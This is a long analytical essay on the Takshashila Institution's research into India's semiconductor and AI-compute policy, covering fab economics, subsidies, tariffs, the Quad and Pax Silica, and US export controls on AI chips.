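The cost of chip factories, or fabs, explains much of this. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Chip Wars #3* (2025), a blog post on the book, repeats the 18-month version. Under Rock's law, the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore’s Law and Rock’s Law* (2025) traces the name to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, and puts the price of a single advanced fab above $10 billion.

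Over 12 years, the two laws imply 64 times as many transistors on a chip and a fab that costs eight times as much. Each transistor gets far cheaper, but only for a company that can pay for the fab and keep it busy. Suppose a $10 billion fab can process 50,000 wafers a month and its equipment is out of date after five years. If it runs full for those five years, it processes 3 million wafers, and the fab costs about $3,300 per wafer. If it runs half full, the cost is about $6,700 per wafer, and a rival with a full fab can undercut it.

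Most chip companies stopped trying to keep up and sent their designs to contract manufacturers, mainly in East Asia, which fill one fab with many customers' orders. *Semiconductor Geopolitics* (Kumar, 2024), a book review in Takshashila's own journal, describes the pattern the book finds there, in which a country began with US technology, learned to manufacture for export, built up local suppliers and finally moved into design.

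India instead started with design, although it also had a state-owned fab in Chandigarh, Semiconductor Complex Limited. Takshashila Institution's *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India?* (2026), another review of the book, says the fab was not far behind the leading edge in the 1980s. But it made specialised chips, largely for the space programme, and had too little revenue to keep up. Meanwhile, foreign companies hired Indian designers. Kotasthane and Manchi write that by 2010 India was handling more complex designs than China, though Indian companies owned little of the intellectual property.

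The economics of fabs also help explain why the book argues for keeping an adversary dependent. Continued sales keep the adversary's own chipmakers short of customers and allow the supplier to threaten a cut-off. If the supplier does cut off sales, the adversary's companies have to buy at home, and their orders fill domestic fabs that had been half empty.

This works only while the rival is willing to stay dependent. If dependence gives the seller power, India's cheap imports of Chinese chips also give China power over India, whether or not Beijing planned it.

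Kotasthane and Manchi call the use of chips in statecraft "siliconcraft". Their book includes a table of objectives, the instruments that might achieve them and the unintended effects of each. Kumar found this useful but wanted more detail on existing partnerships, since companies from cooperating countries still compete for the same customers. Kotasthane and Manchi expect that the billions governments are spending will diversify the supply chain only slightly.

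### India's strengths and weaknesses

*India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Tripathy, Rajput and colleagues, 2021) appeared in August 2021, four months before the government approved its chip subsidies. Kotasthane was one of its four authors. The paper assessed each stage of the industry using a SWOT analysis, which sorts internal factors into strengths and weaknesses and external ones into opportunities and threats.

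| | Design | Fabrication | Packaging and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strengths** | Experienced engineers who handle whole designs | Local designers who could become customers | Cheap labour; growing phone assembly |
| **Weaknesses** | Few Indian-owned designs; little start-up capital | Only small state-backed fabs; shortage of capital, pure water and steady power | Few local fabs to supply wafers |
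| **Opportunities** | Emigrants who might return; distrust of Chinese suppliers | Older processes and speciality chips | Buyers looking beyond China and Taiwan |
| **Threats** | Rising costs | Larger subsidies elsewhere | Vietnam; cheap Chinese competition; growing need for research |

Tripathy and colleagues found design the most promising stage for India. The country had about 30,000 engineers working on nearly 3,000 chips a year, but its companies mostly sold the engineers' labour to foreign firms. Ready-made circuit blocks for a new chip could cost around $2 million, too much for many start-ups. India also lacked a service that lets several designers share one wafer and split the cost of prototypes. It spent 0.65 per cent of national output on research in all fields, against 2.4 per cent in China.

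They advised against building fabs for the most advanced chips. A production line for 5-nanometre chips cost about $5.4 billion, and they estimated that it would take at least ten years to break even, by which time the technology might have changed completely. Cars, medical equipment and many wireless devices use chips made with 90-nanometre or older processes. The machines for these processes are cheaper, and demand for the chips lasts longer. They also favoured fabs for gallium nitride, a material that suits 5G radio equipment.

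Their case on packaging is weaker. They wrote that it might not be practical to bring finished wafers to India, package them and export the chips. But Malaysia built a large industry in much this way, as the programme's own paper on tariffs described two years later. Cheap labour and duty-free imports made up for its distance from the fabs.

Some of the figures are unreliable. Tripathy and colleagues credit Indian design houses with $33.1 billion of added value in 2020, which would be $1.1 million for each of the 30,000 engineers. The $33.1 billion probably includes much more than chip design. An appendix gives the budget of a scheme for phone makers as about $540 billion, roughly 100 times its real size. These mistakes do not overturn the ranking of the three stages, but a SWOT table is a weak basis for a ranking because it lists factors without weighing them. It cannot show whether a rupee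 spent on design would achieve more than a rupee spent on packaging.

The book similarly recommends a twenty-year roadmap instead of annual plans, more research spending, and a 40-nanometre fab. Kumar would have chosen 28 nanometres, which is more efficient and has more uses. He also found it odd that the book proposed putting new money into the Chandigarh fab to supply the armed forces, when the book's own history of the fab showed how badly it had done on government budgets. He thought a private fab could do the job better.

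### The Quad and Taiwan

If no country can do everything, India needs partners, and Kotasthane proposed starting with the Quad. He wrote the Takshashila Institution's case for a Quad semiconductor partnership in April 2021 for a research institute in Singapore, arguing that the four members' strengths complement each other. American companies earned 62 per cent of the world's fabless chip revenue in 2018. Two Japanese companies made 57 per cent of silicon wafers. Australia had gallium, indium and other raw materials, and India had engineers.

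He gave two reasons why a country could not become self-sufficient. The first was that even a successful fab meets only current needs. TSMC was planning a $12 billion, 5-nanometre plant in Arizona, and he expected the process to be behind the leading edge by the time production started in 2024. The second was that a fab still needs thousands of suppliers. Even Intel, which then made most of the chips it designed, bought from 16,000 suppliers. Tripathy and colleagues cite an estimate that self-sufficient local supply chains worldwide would have required at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment.

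Kotasthane was right about the Arizona plant's technology, but the rising cost of fabs, described by Rock's law, did not deter TSMC. By 2024 its planned American investment had grown to about $65 billion. A rich country can keep paying for new fabs for longer than he implied. India can afford less, so his argument applies more strongly there.

Besides keeping China from dominating the supply chain, he wanted the Quad to outpace it and even restrict its access if relations worsened. His main proposals were:

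- a consortium to build fabs across the four countries, including fabs for older chips, with preferential access for the members' own designers
- joint work on RISC-V and gallium nitride
- cheaper access to design software through a common fund
- easier visas, technology transfer and patent applications within the group

The consortium would spread risk and keep four governments from paying for the same thing. But each government would want the fab and its jobs in its own country, and Kotasthane did not suggest how to choose the site. He foresaw, though, that national ambitions could prevent cooperation.

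Quad leaders launched a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative in September 2021, according to Takshashila Institution's *What the Quad must do to build a resilient semiconductor chain*. A follow-up brief from the Singapore institute ISAS (2021) described this as a sign that the members accepted the need to work together. In September 2024, the leaders welcomed an arrangement for cooperating during chip shortages, a much more modest step than jointly funding a fab.

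The Quad's largest gap was in advanced manufacturing, and Taiwan was the obvious country to fill it. Taiwanese companies earned 73 per cent of the world's contract-manufacturing revenue in 2018. But Kotasthane wanted the four members to begin alone, because he thought Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union might be reluctant to commit to confronting China. He would add them later, issue by issue. He and Arjun Gargeyas made a separate case for working with Taiwan in *Complement to Succeed*.

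Bhandari (2024), in *Taiwan-India Chips Cooperation and the Logic of Choosing India*, explains what each side could gain. India has about a quarter of the world's chip designers and a growing electronics market, while Taiwan knows how to run fabs. He recommends industrial parks where Taiwanese firms can settle together, and tax credits, which companies often prefer to grants because they leave research decisions to the company. He also argues that India has a niche because TSMC's foreign plants are all advanced. But he reports that TSMC's Japanese subsidiary planned to keep making chips with processes as old as 40 nanometres, which weakens this argument.

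Taiwan's main contribution so far is to the Tata fab at Dholera. Powerchip appears to be supplying technology rather than much money, so Tata and Indian taxpayers carry most of the financial risk. Bhandari reports that the fab will use processes from 28 to 110 nanometres. This range is close to what the programme recommended in 2021 and includes the 28-nanometre process that Kumar preferred.

### Tariffs and the Information Technology Agreement

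The programme's view is that tariffs matter as much as subsidies. In *Harnessing trade policy to build India's semiconductor industry*, Kotasthane and Gargeyas (2022) argue that open markets and technology transfer did much to build the chip industries of Taiwan and Japan, and that governments underrate both. Chips and their materials cross many borders during production, so a country that taxes imports makes production there more expensive.

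Suppose, for example, that an Indian factory imports parts worth $150 and sells the finished phone abroad for $200. A 10 per cent tariff on the parts adds $15 to its costs. India's subsidy for phone makers pays 4 to 6 per cent of additional sales, or $8 to $12 on that phone, which is less than the tariff. Exporters can reclaim some duties, which reduces the loss, but they have to file paperwork and wait for the money.

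*Analysing India's Position on the Information Technology Agreement* (Sahu and Karandikar, 2023) examines the treaty at the centre of this debate. Members of the 1996 agreement, known as ITA-1, abolish tariffs on computers, telecommunications equipment, chips and other listed goods. India joined in 1997 but stayed out of a 2015 expansion, ITA-2, which added 201 product categories. In April 2023, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that some of India's tariffs broke its existing commitments.

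Indian officials have blamed ITA-1 for exposing local manufacturers to imports before they were ready, but Sahu and Karandikar blame the lack of a suitable industrial and investment policy. They point to other countries that joined and did well. Vietnam exported no electronics in 1990 but was the world's eighth-largest exporter of them by 2019, and Malaysia exported $103 billion of electronic and communications equipment in 2021. They recommend that India honour ITA-1, study how ITA-2 would affect its other industries, and negotiate free-trade agreements with countries important in electronics.

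Their comparison cannot show how much the treaty achieved, because they chose countries that already had a significant place in the industry. Intel, for example, opened its plant in Malaysia in 1972, long before the agreement. India had the same zero tariffs as the successful countries and did not succeed, which suggests that low tariffs are not enough. It is harder to tell from these cases whether low tariffs are necessary, but there is good reason to think they help exporters, because tariffs make components more expensive.

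The opposing view has strong support in Delhi. In 2021 the state-backed Centre for WTO Studies argued that there was little evidence ITA-1 had helped India (MediaNama, 2021). In December 2025 a parliamentary committee concluded that removing tariffs had exposed an underdeveloped electronics industry (PRS Legislative Research, *Standing Committee Report Summary*). Takshashila's paper did reach officials, and a report from a government training institute names the paper among the research it drew on (NICF, 2024).

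### China's legacy chips

Low tariffs on components help companies that assemble phones but can hurt companies that make chips. The programme advises India to build fabs for older processes and also to keep its commitments under ITA-1, which covers semiconductors. These two recommendations are in tension, because the Dholera fab would have to sell in India without tariff protection, in the part of the market where China is adding capacity fastest.

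Tripathy and colleagues saw China's expansion mainly as an opportunity, because nervous buyers would look for other suppliers. They listed dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, as a threat only to packaging. Dumping is at least as serious a threat to a fab, which has to run near full capacity to cover its fixed costs. India could respond with anti-dumping duties, which trade rules allow, but these would raise costs for the electronics factories that the programme is meant to help.

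The Takshashila Institution's *USA's Options to Counter China's Increasing Dominance in Legacy Chips* considers tariffs, subsidies and equipment restrictions. A tariff on the chips themselves is the simplest measure, but it would not cover most Chinese legacy chips, which enter the United States inside finished goods. A tariff on chips inside those goods would reach further, but customs officers would need to know which chips are in products such as washing machines. Subsidies for other producers avoid that difficulty but cost more. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment could slow new Chinese fabs but would not affect those already running.

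So far Washington has relied mostly on tariffs. It raised the rate on Chinese semiconductors from 25 to 50 per cent in January 2025. That December it announced a further tariff on them, with the rate set at zero until June 2027. These tariffs could help India by sending American buyers to Dholera, but they could also hurt it, because Chinese fabs that lose American customers will look for others, and India is a large market with no tariff on chips.

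### Which hardware to restrict

Chinese chips are a security problem for India as well as a commercial one. Bhandari reports that India's chip imports, mostly from China, nearly doubled in three years as phone assembly grew. A worked example shows how the scoring method in the programme's *Securing the Electronic Hardware Supply Chain* might sort products containing Chinese chips.

Suppose officials rate the importance of the sector, the product's vulnerability, the harm a restriction would prevent and its cost from 1 to 5, then add the first three and subtract the cost. They bar suppliers from a hostile country if the score is 9 or more, require security tests if it is 5 to 8, and leave the product alone if it is lower. Hypothetical ratings for three cases might look like this:

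| Product and use | Sector | Vulnerability | Harm prevented | Cost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network camera in a power station | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 | Bar |
| The same camera in a shop | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Leave alone |
| Communications module in household electricity meters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Test |

The camera's two scores differ mainly because an intruder in a power station can do far more damage. The meters are harder to judge, because someone who controlled millions of them might be able to cut off whole cities, yet replacing the supplier would be very expensive. If officials give cost twice the weight, the power-station camera scores 9 and stays barred, while the meter module drops to 2 and does not even have to be tested. Because a small change in the formula decides the most important case, officials should publish the results under several sets of weights.

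Scoring products one at a time can also hide their combined risk. A country might find that no single Chinese chip deserves a restriction and still depend on China for most of its chips. Officials would need a separate limit on China's share. India's rules for surveillance cameras resemble the middle option in the example. The government has ordered security checks on connected devices and cameras, a market in which Chinese firms such as Hikvision are strong.

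### What the subsidies have bought

India tried to attract chipmakers in 2007 and 2013 and failed both times. In 2007 it offered to pay 20 to 25 per cent of a project's capital cost, which Carnegie Endowment's *Is India Ready for Semiconductor Manufacturing?* (2023) considers inadequate for a country that then had a small electronics market. The later India Semiconductor Mission raised the central government's share to as much as half, and states add more. Even so, ThePrint reports that two of the first three large proposals stalled, one from a venture between Vedanta and Foxconn and the other from a venture called ISMC.

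Approvals began in June 2023 and reached ten by August 2025, with planned investment of about ₹1.6 trillion (roughly $18 billion).

| Company | Place | Product | Planned investment (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tata and Powerchip | Dholera, Gujarat | Silicon fab | 91,500 |
| Tata | Jagiroad, Assam | Packaging | 27,100 |
| Micron | Sanand, Gujarat | Memory packaging | 22,500 |
| CG Power, Renesas and Stars | Sanand, Gujarat | Packaging | 7,600 |
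| HCL and Foxconn | Jewar, Uttar Pradesh | Display-driver chips | 3,700 |
| Kaynes | Sanand, Gujarat | Packaging | 3,300 |
| SiCSem | Bhubaneswar, Odisha | Silicon-carbide fab | 2,100 |
| 3D Glass Solutions | Bhubaneswar, Odisha | Advanced packaging | 1,900 |
| ASIP | Andhra Pradesh | Packaging | 500 |
| CDIL | Mohali, Punjab | Power devices | 100 |

In April 2026 Kotasthane counted eight packaging plants and one commercial silicon fab under construction, and wrote that India did not yet make chips on a commercial scale. His numbers match the approved list, except for the silicon-carbide fab, but "under construction" was already out of date for some of the plants. CG Power's venture had opened a pilot line in August 2025, Kaynes had shipped its first packaged modules that October, and Micron had opened its plant in February 2026. He was right that India did not yet fabricate chips on a commercial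 scale. When work at Dholera began in March 2024, the government expected the first chip by December 2026, and two years later Tata was still building the fab.

Packaging plants came first in India, although Tripathy and colleagues had thought packaging would be prohibitively expensive without fabs nearby. Large subsidies reduced the expense. The central and Gujarat governments agreed to cover about 70 per cent of the cost of Micron's plant. Micron also supplies the plant with wafers from its own fabs abroad, an advantage that an independent packaging firm lacks. The finding will be better tested when plants that package chips for other companies have to expand without public money.

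The programme's *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India?* admits that the book's account of India needs updating in light of these projects. NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, now uses language close to the programme's. Its ten-year roadmap, *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026), says that India must choose a few priorities and "go deep". But its list of candidates is still broad, and includes design, advanced packaging and compound semiconductors such as gallium nitride.

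### Indian-owned designs

Chip design was Takshashila's first choice for public support, but the government has spent the least on it. The Design Linked Incentive (DLI), which began with the mission in December 2021, had a budget of ₹1,000 crore, or about 1.3 per cent of the mission's ₹76,000 crore. It repays up to half of a company's eligible design costs, to a maximum of ₹15 crore per application, and later pays the company an amount equal to a small share of its sales. It also gives start-ups access to design software, as Takshashila had urged.

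Ownership matters because the owner of a design collects the profit on every chip sold and decides where to manufacture and whom to supply, whereas a design-services firm receives a one-time fee. Kotasthane observes that nearly all of the 25 largest fabless companies have a design centre in India. If they moved those centres, India would keep the engineers but lose much of the influence the programme is meant to gain from them.

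The scheme's notification estimated that all domestic chip-design companies together earned less than ₹150 crore a year, about $20 million. The government hoped to create at least 20 companies with sales above ₹1,500 crore each within five years. That would have made the industry at least 200 times larger by the end of 2026.

By January 2026 the government counted 24 supported projects and 16 tape-outs, or finished designs sent to a fab. This is real progress for an industry that had so few products, and the projects include chips for energy meters, surveillance cameras and satellite communications. But a tape-out is an early milestone, and companies still have to test the chips, fix them, find customers and make them at a competitive price. The count also doesn't show revenue, which the original target measured.

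The size of the grants may explain part of the gap. When the scheme began, ₹15 crore was worth about $2 million, roughly what Tripathy and colleagues said a start-up might pay for its circuit blocks alone. That can be enough for a simple chip on an old process, but an advanced processor costs many times more. Start-ups also lack customers. Tripathy and colleagues had listed weak demand from India's defence and other strategic sectors among the reasons investors stayed away, and a design grant does not increase that demand. In February 2026 the government announced a second phase of the mission that gives more attention to equipment, materials and Indian intellectual property.

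Kumar thinks the book is too optimistic about open hardware, which the programme recommends as a cheaper route to Indian designs. He says open hardware is about twenty years behind open software. Hardware engineers guard the details that give their products an advantage. Using an open instruction set such as RISC-V saves a company the licence fee, but that is only a small part of the cost, and the company still needs expensive skills to turn the instruction set into a fast processor.

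### Too much subsidy or too little

Some academics and a former governor of India's central bank doubt that subsidies for fabs are a cost-effective way to build the chip industry, and would rather the money went to research. Bhandari replies that the mission also supports packaging and trains engineers, which answers a complaint that the scheme is narrow but doesn't address its cost.

Tata expects its Assam plant to create 27,000 jobs, about 15,000 of them at the plant itself. If the central government pays half of the ₹27,100 crore cost, it will spend about ₹90 lakh, or roughly $100,000, per direct job. The subsidy would be hard to justify by jobs alone. The better argument is that the plant will attract suppliers and train people who go on to start other companies. None of the programme's studies estimates how large that benefit might be.

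Supporters of a larger domestic effort draw the opposite lesson from the same history. India Foundation's *Silicon Saffron* argues that the chip shortage and the use of trade as a weapon mean India can no longer design chips and leave others to make them, and that the current effort has "crossed the point of no return". The failures of 2007 and 2013 support their view, since companies came only when the subsidy was large.

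Tripathy and colleagues instead attributed the failures to India's aiming at leading-edge processes. The government raised the subsidy in December 2021, and in 2022 it began to offer older processes the same support as advanced ones. Because these changes came so close together, the approvals since then cannot show which one mattered more. If the choice of process mattered more, India may be paying larger subsidies than it needs to.

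It is too early to tell which side is right. The opening of a plant with 70 per cent of its cost covered by the government is weak evidence of success. Better evidence would be a second plant that the same company builds with less help, or a customer outside India who stays after the first contract. *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem*, from the American think tank CSIS, also warns of gaps in infrastructure, complicated regulation and a shortage of suitable workers, which a capital subsidy does not fix.

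### Pax Silica

In 2021 Kotasthane wanted an international partnership and advised the Quad to start it alone, because he expected other countries to hesitate. The United States launched such a partnership, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a larger group that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia but not India, which joined later.

The Takshashila Institution published *Pax Silica Minus India* while India was outside the grouping, then *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* after India signed in February 2026. In DNN24's *Pax Silica* (2026), a republished article from that spring, Kotasthane explained the grouping as a response to risks in the chip supply chain. Companies had spread production among specialised centres to make chips faster and cheaper, and the pandemic and political conflict then exposed those risks. He had applied the same reasoning to the Quad five years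 earlier.

His April brief is more guarded about what India has gained. Membership is meant to help the country obtain chips, design software and manufacturing equipment, but it guarantees no quantity or price. The founding declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so a member that loses access cannot go to court. This may not matter much for the plants India is building now, because equipment for older processes is easier to buy. It matters more for advanced AI chips and for any future attempt to make them.

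Membership in Pax Silica could also bring obligations that conflict with the programme's other advice. Because the group exists to reduce reliance on China, it may ask India to keep out Chinese suppliers, including manufacturers that Kotasthane would welcome because India could learn from them. He has already written that India should resist pressure to join any coalition that tries to restrict the worldwide release of open-source AI models. Pax Silica has not asked for such restrictions, but its members include the government with the strongest reason to seek them.

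## Calculations of India's access to compute and its AI strategy

A year before India joined Pax Silica, the United States planned to limit India's access to AI chips under its new AI Diffusion Framework. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, a Takshashila post from 31 January, Sahu and Rao (2025) concluded that the framework did not limit India to 50,000 advanced GPUs. That number was the ceiling on one of four routes by which Indian buyers could have obtained chips, and another route allowed far more.

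### Four routes to chips

The rule set its limits in processing power rather than number of chips, so Sahu and Rao converted them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The newer B200 has about 2.2 times the H100's processing power, so each one would have used up about 2.2 times as much of a buyer's allowance.

| Route | Limit in H100-equivalents | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| National validated end user | 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026, 320,000 by 2027 | Each company that Washington authorised |
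| One-time licences | 50,000 in total to 2027, or 100,000 with an agreement between the governments | The whole country, first come, first served |
| Exemption for small orders | 1,700 a year | Each company, for work short of frontier AI |
| General validated end user | None stated | Unclear; the scheme dates from 2007 |

If Washington had authorised *a* companies, and *s* small buyers had used the exemption in full for three years, India's total to the end of 2027 would have been

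320,000*a* + 50,000 + 5,100*s*

The total is 421,000 with one authorised company and ten small buyers, but 101,000 with no authorised company. Most of the larger total therefore depended on permission that Washington could refuse. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that any company would get permission without assurances between the two governments. An applicant would also have had to meet American security standards and remove Chinese suppliers. They left out another route, which let American cloud companies place up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one second-tier country.

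Two of their comparisons are wrong. They wrote that Meta trained Llama 3 on 350,000 H100s, but that was the number Meta planned to own, and its training clusters had about 24,000 each. They also attributed about 50,000 H100-equivalents to DeepSeek's R1, but that was an outside estimate of the company's whole stock. The correct numbers strengthen their argument, since even the 50,000 licensed chips would have been more than either company used to train one model.

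Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* went further and claimed that India "could have gotten all the chips it wanted" for the next few years. That was true of the 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission was then planning. But by February 2026 the government wanted another 25,000, mostly B200s, according to Takshashila's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Those alone come to about 55,000 H100-equivalents, more than the basic licence limit, so India would have needed an agreement or an authorised company within about a year. In April 2026, Kotasthane still wrote that the framework would have capped India's imports at 50,000, although his own programme had corrected that reading 15 months earlier.

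The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, so no Indian company bought chips under the quotas. The repeal did remove uncertainty about the rule's effects. The Takshashila Institution had worried that the Indian offices of multinationals might have to ask permission for chips, and that investment and skilled people would move to first-tier countries. The Carnegie Endowment reported similar concerns from a meeting of Indian and American officials and experts that April, where the main fear was that American companies would build less AI infrastructure in India.

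Kotasthane's more general objection was that the framework broke Tinbergen's rule, which holds that a government needs a separate policy instrument for each target. The US government wanted a single export control to preserve its lead in AI, manage security risks, keep American companies selling and serve its foreign policy.

In *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, Prasad, Reddy and Panicker predicted that controls would persist in other forms after the repeal. The US government had already issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips and against training Chinese models on American chips, and some lawmakers wanted chips to report their location. The US government's November 2026 rule on foreign computing facilities that serve Chinese firms fits the prediction.

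### Public money for compute

The programme opposed large public spending on compute from the start. In *GoI's Rs 10,000 crore plan for a 'sovereign AI' computing infrastructure*, published in Moneycontrol, Bharath Reddy argued that the plan was not the best use of public funds and that the government should concentrate on what private companies do not usually provide. After the repeal, Takshashila added that the government should reconsider its own purchases because Indian companies could now buy all the chips they needed. But the same analysis held that the quotas would not have constrained India anyway. If so, the repeal changed little, and Reddy's original reason is stronger than the one based on the repeal.

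The word "purchases" is also misleading, because the mission mostly subsidises GPUs that private companies own and rent out through a government portal. These companies therefore lose more money than the taxpayer does when a GPU goes unrented.

The government's press office, PIB, gave an early total for the scheme. *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025) and *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) give counts of its users. Singh's Business Standard article, *India's AI compute race*, gives figures for the end of June 2026.

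| Date | GPUs on offer | Use and money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 18,693, of which 10,000 available at first | | PIB |
| May 2025 | Over 34,000 | 144 users by September | Sen |
| February 2026 | 38,000 | Over 300 users; over ₹1,200 crore allocated | Goswami and colleagues |
| February 2026 | About 40,000 | Just over 300 users; 15,114 GPUs in use | Takshashila Institution |
| June 2026 | Over 38,000 | About ₹65 per GPU-hour | Singh |

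A GPU on offer is one that a company has agreed to rent at a set price. The government allocates some of these to approved users. In February 2026 the portal counted about 38 per cent of the GPUs on offer as in use. That figure may include chips that a start-up had reserved but was not running, because the portal's count does not measure how much each chip is used.

This explains how two Takshashila publications could disagree in the same month. *Democratising Compute in India* called the portal "heavily underutilized" in substance, citing idle GPUs, while the annual report cited the money allocated and conceded that its authors had been wrong to forecast too little demand. The amount allocated is a weak test of demand, though. Goswami and colleagues called ₹1,200 crore on par for a five-year budget, but compute gets nearly half of the mission's ₹10,372 crore, and allocating it evenly would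 have reached about ₹1,800 crore by then.

The total on offer is uncertain. Sunil Gupta, who runs the largest supplier, Yotta, said in Dataquest's *We will multiply India's compute capacity 25–30 times* that his company had 10,000 GPUs and that this was more than 75 per cent of India's capacity. That would put India's total at about 13,300, fewer than the portal's count of GPUs in use. Gupta may have been counting only the most capable chips, or suppliers may not yet have installed all the GPUs they had promised. In Business Today's *Budget 2026 must scale IndiaAI Mission* (2026), he said that demand had outpaced early estimates, but he was asking for a larger budget from which Yotta would profit.

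Sen took low use as a sign that few Indian firms want high-performance compute, and she feared that subsidised prices would drive out new suppliers. *Democratising Compute in India* suggested bureaucracy as another explanation, since a start-up needs official recognition and proof of experience in AI before it can apply. Singh's interviews give some support to this explanation. One consultant, Abhijeet Kate, complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which makes it risky to begin a long job. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm mentioned past breakdowns at the public supercomputer AIRAWAT. The usage figures do not distinguish a lack of demand from demand among people who cannot plan around such problems.

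### The five layers

In his April 2026 brief, Kotasthane looks more broadly at what India lacks, rating the country on each of the five layers of Jensen Huang's scheme.

| Layer | India's position |
|---|---|
| Energy | Weak: little electricity per person, and regulation that slows new supply |
| Chips | Many designers, mostly working on foreign-owned designs; no manufacturing on a commercial scale |
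| Infrastructure | About 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, roughly a tenth of the American or Chinese level; hot weather and slow construction |
| Models | An early start, chiefly Sarvam's model with 105 billion parameters |
| Applications | Strong: large IT-services companies and a huge market |

He calls India a "consumer-integrator", meaning that it integrates chips and models that others make into products and services. He argues that India therefore needs dependable access to every layer but should seek its bargaining power in applications.

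The rating for applications matters most to this strategy but has the least evidence behind it. Kotasthane points to three decades of success in IT services, but much of that business is selling the labour of programmers and support staff, and AI can now do some of that work. In their annual report, his colleagues expect AI to force restructuring in entry-level IT services. The same companies might earn more by installing AI for clients than they lose to automation, but Kotasthane gives no figures for either.

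*AI Adoption – Think Tasks, not Jobs*, a 2024 paper from the programme, covers this layer. The distinction between tasks and jobs is common in labour economics. A call-centre worker, for example, answers questions, calms angry customers and writes up each call. If writing up calls takes a tenth of the day and software takes it over, the software does not do any worker's whole job, but an employer with a fixed number of calls could manage with nine workers instead of ten.

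This kind of adoption mostly requires running and adapting models rather than training new ones. Kate told Singh that more than 60 per cent of start-ups requesting subsidised GPUs wanted them for such work, although training still took about 80 per cent of the GPU hours. These figures are one consultant's estimates, but they suggest that a few companies training large models use most of the compute.

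Kotasthane thinks complete AI sovereignty is "neither achievable nor desirable". He would seek independence only where a foreign supplier's refusal to supply AI would endanger the country, namely in military AI, intelligence analysis and the protection of critical infrastructure. Even there, he thinks adapted open models would be enough.

He cites Sarvam's model as proof that this can work, which is odd because he also says Sarvam trained it from scratch. The model also ran on the subsidised compute that his programme had criticised, so if it is a success, it is evidence for the mission.

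### Should India train a frontier model?

Others want India to be independent in every layer of AI. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) quotes the view that sovereignty "has to be built across all these layers", from chips to applications. BasisPoint Insight's *India Risks Becoming Data Rich But Cognition Poor In The AI Era* argues that reliance on foreign models is brittle in a crisis and that the government should fund Indian language models as infrastructure, with capital budgets instead of pilot grants. The Carnegie Endowment argued in February 2025 that India should aim to lead in cutting-edge research as well as applications, but it gave researchers and Indian-language data as much weight as compute.

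According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, Sarvam won the IndiaAI Mission's largest single subsidy, ₹98.68 crore (about $11.5 million), towards the use of 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, at a subsidy of ₹55 each. The government confirmed that it would make the models public after people in the industry pressed for it.

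If all 4,096 GPUs had run for six months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would have performed about

4,096 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (1.6 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. Sarvam could not have used all of it to train one model, because a lab spends much of its compute on experiments, failed attempts and smaller models. Still, the calculation suggests that hardware was not the only thing separating Sarvam from DeepSeek.

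IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* describes Sarvam's largest model as competitive with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of similar size that OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Sarvam's model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 98.6 on a set of mathematics problems. The comparison relies on Sarvam's own description and on tests that were already too easy to separate the best models. It supports Kotasthane's modest claim that India can build a useful model, but provides little evidence about whether India could match the most advanced ones.

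Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that one frontier open-weight model would cost $200 million, which is about 17 times Sarvam's subsidy and more than the whole ₹1,200 crore that the mission had allocated by February. The developer would soon have to spend that much again to keep up. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY therefore told Singh that the mission should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving players. Subbarao preferred small allocations for many researchers, with more for those who get results. He added that 50,000 H100s would not help a developer who had too little text in Indian languages.

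Some critics would change how the government spends the money. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* accepts that India needs public support, since it has less than 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, but recommends renting GPUs rather than buying them and making government departments early customers for Indian AI. The mission already works mostly by renting. The advice on customers is more useful because the scheme lacks demand. Arssh Kumar, in *GPUs are not interchangeable in the way the public conversation suggests*, notes that the government pays about 40 per cent of an ordinary user's bill and the whole bill for builders of foundation models. Much of this money eventually reaches Nvidia, so by the standards of Reddy's programme it is hardly an investment in autonomy.

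The two sides are partly arguing about different dangers. The open models Kotasthane favours are a cheap safeguard against a foreign cut-off. But if developers stopped releasing new ones, India would need people who know how to train models, a skill learned through practice. That would justify a few projects the size of Sarvam's, even if none reaches the frontier, but not the much larger sums needed to compete there.

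### Power, water and land for data centres

In her paper on data centres, Sen says that India produces about 20 per cent of the world's data but has only 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity. She wants the country to become a regional hub. Her estimates vary considerably in quality.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in April 2025 | 1.2 GW | A property consultancy's count |
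| Capacity in 2030 | 5 to 17 GW | Industry forecasts |
| Electricity lost between power station and user | 16.64 per cent | Reported losses for 2023–24 |
| Construction cost | $7 per watt, against $10 in the US | Industry averages for 2025 |
| H100s per megawatt (MW) | 714 | Maximum power of the chip, and an assumption that computing takes half the electricity |
| Water per MW | 25.5 million litres a year | An assumed rate |
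| Land per MW | 1 acre | A rule of thumb |

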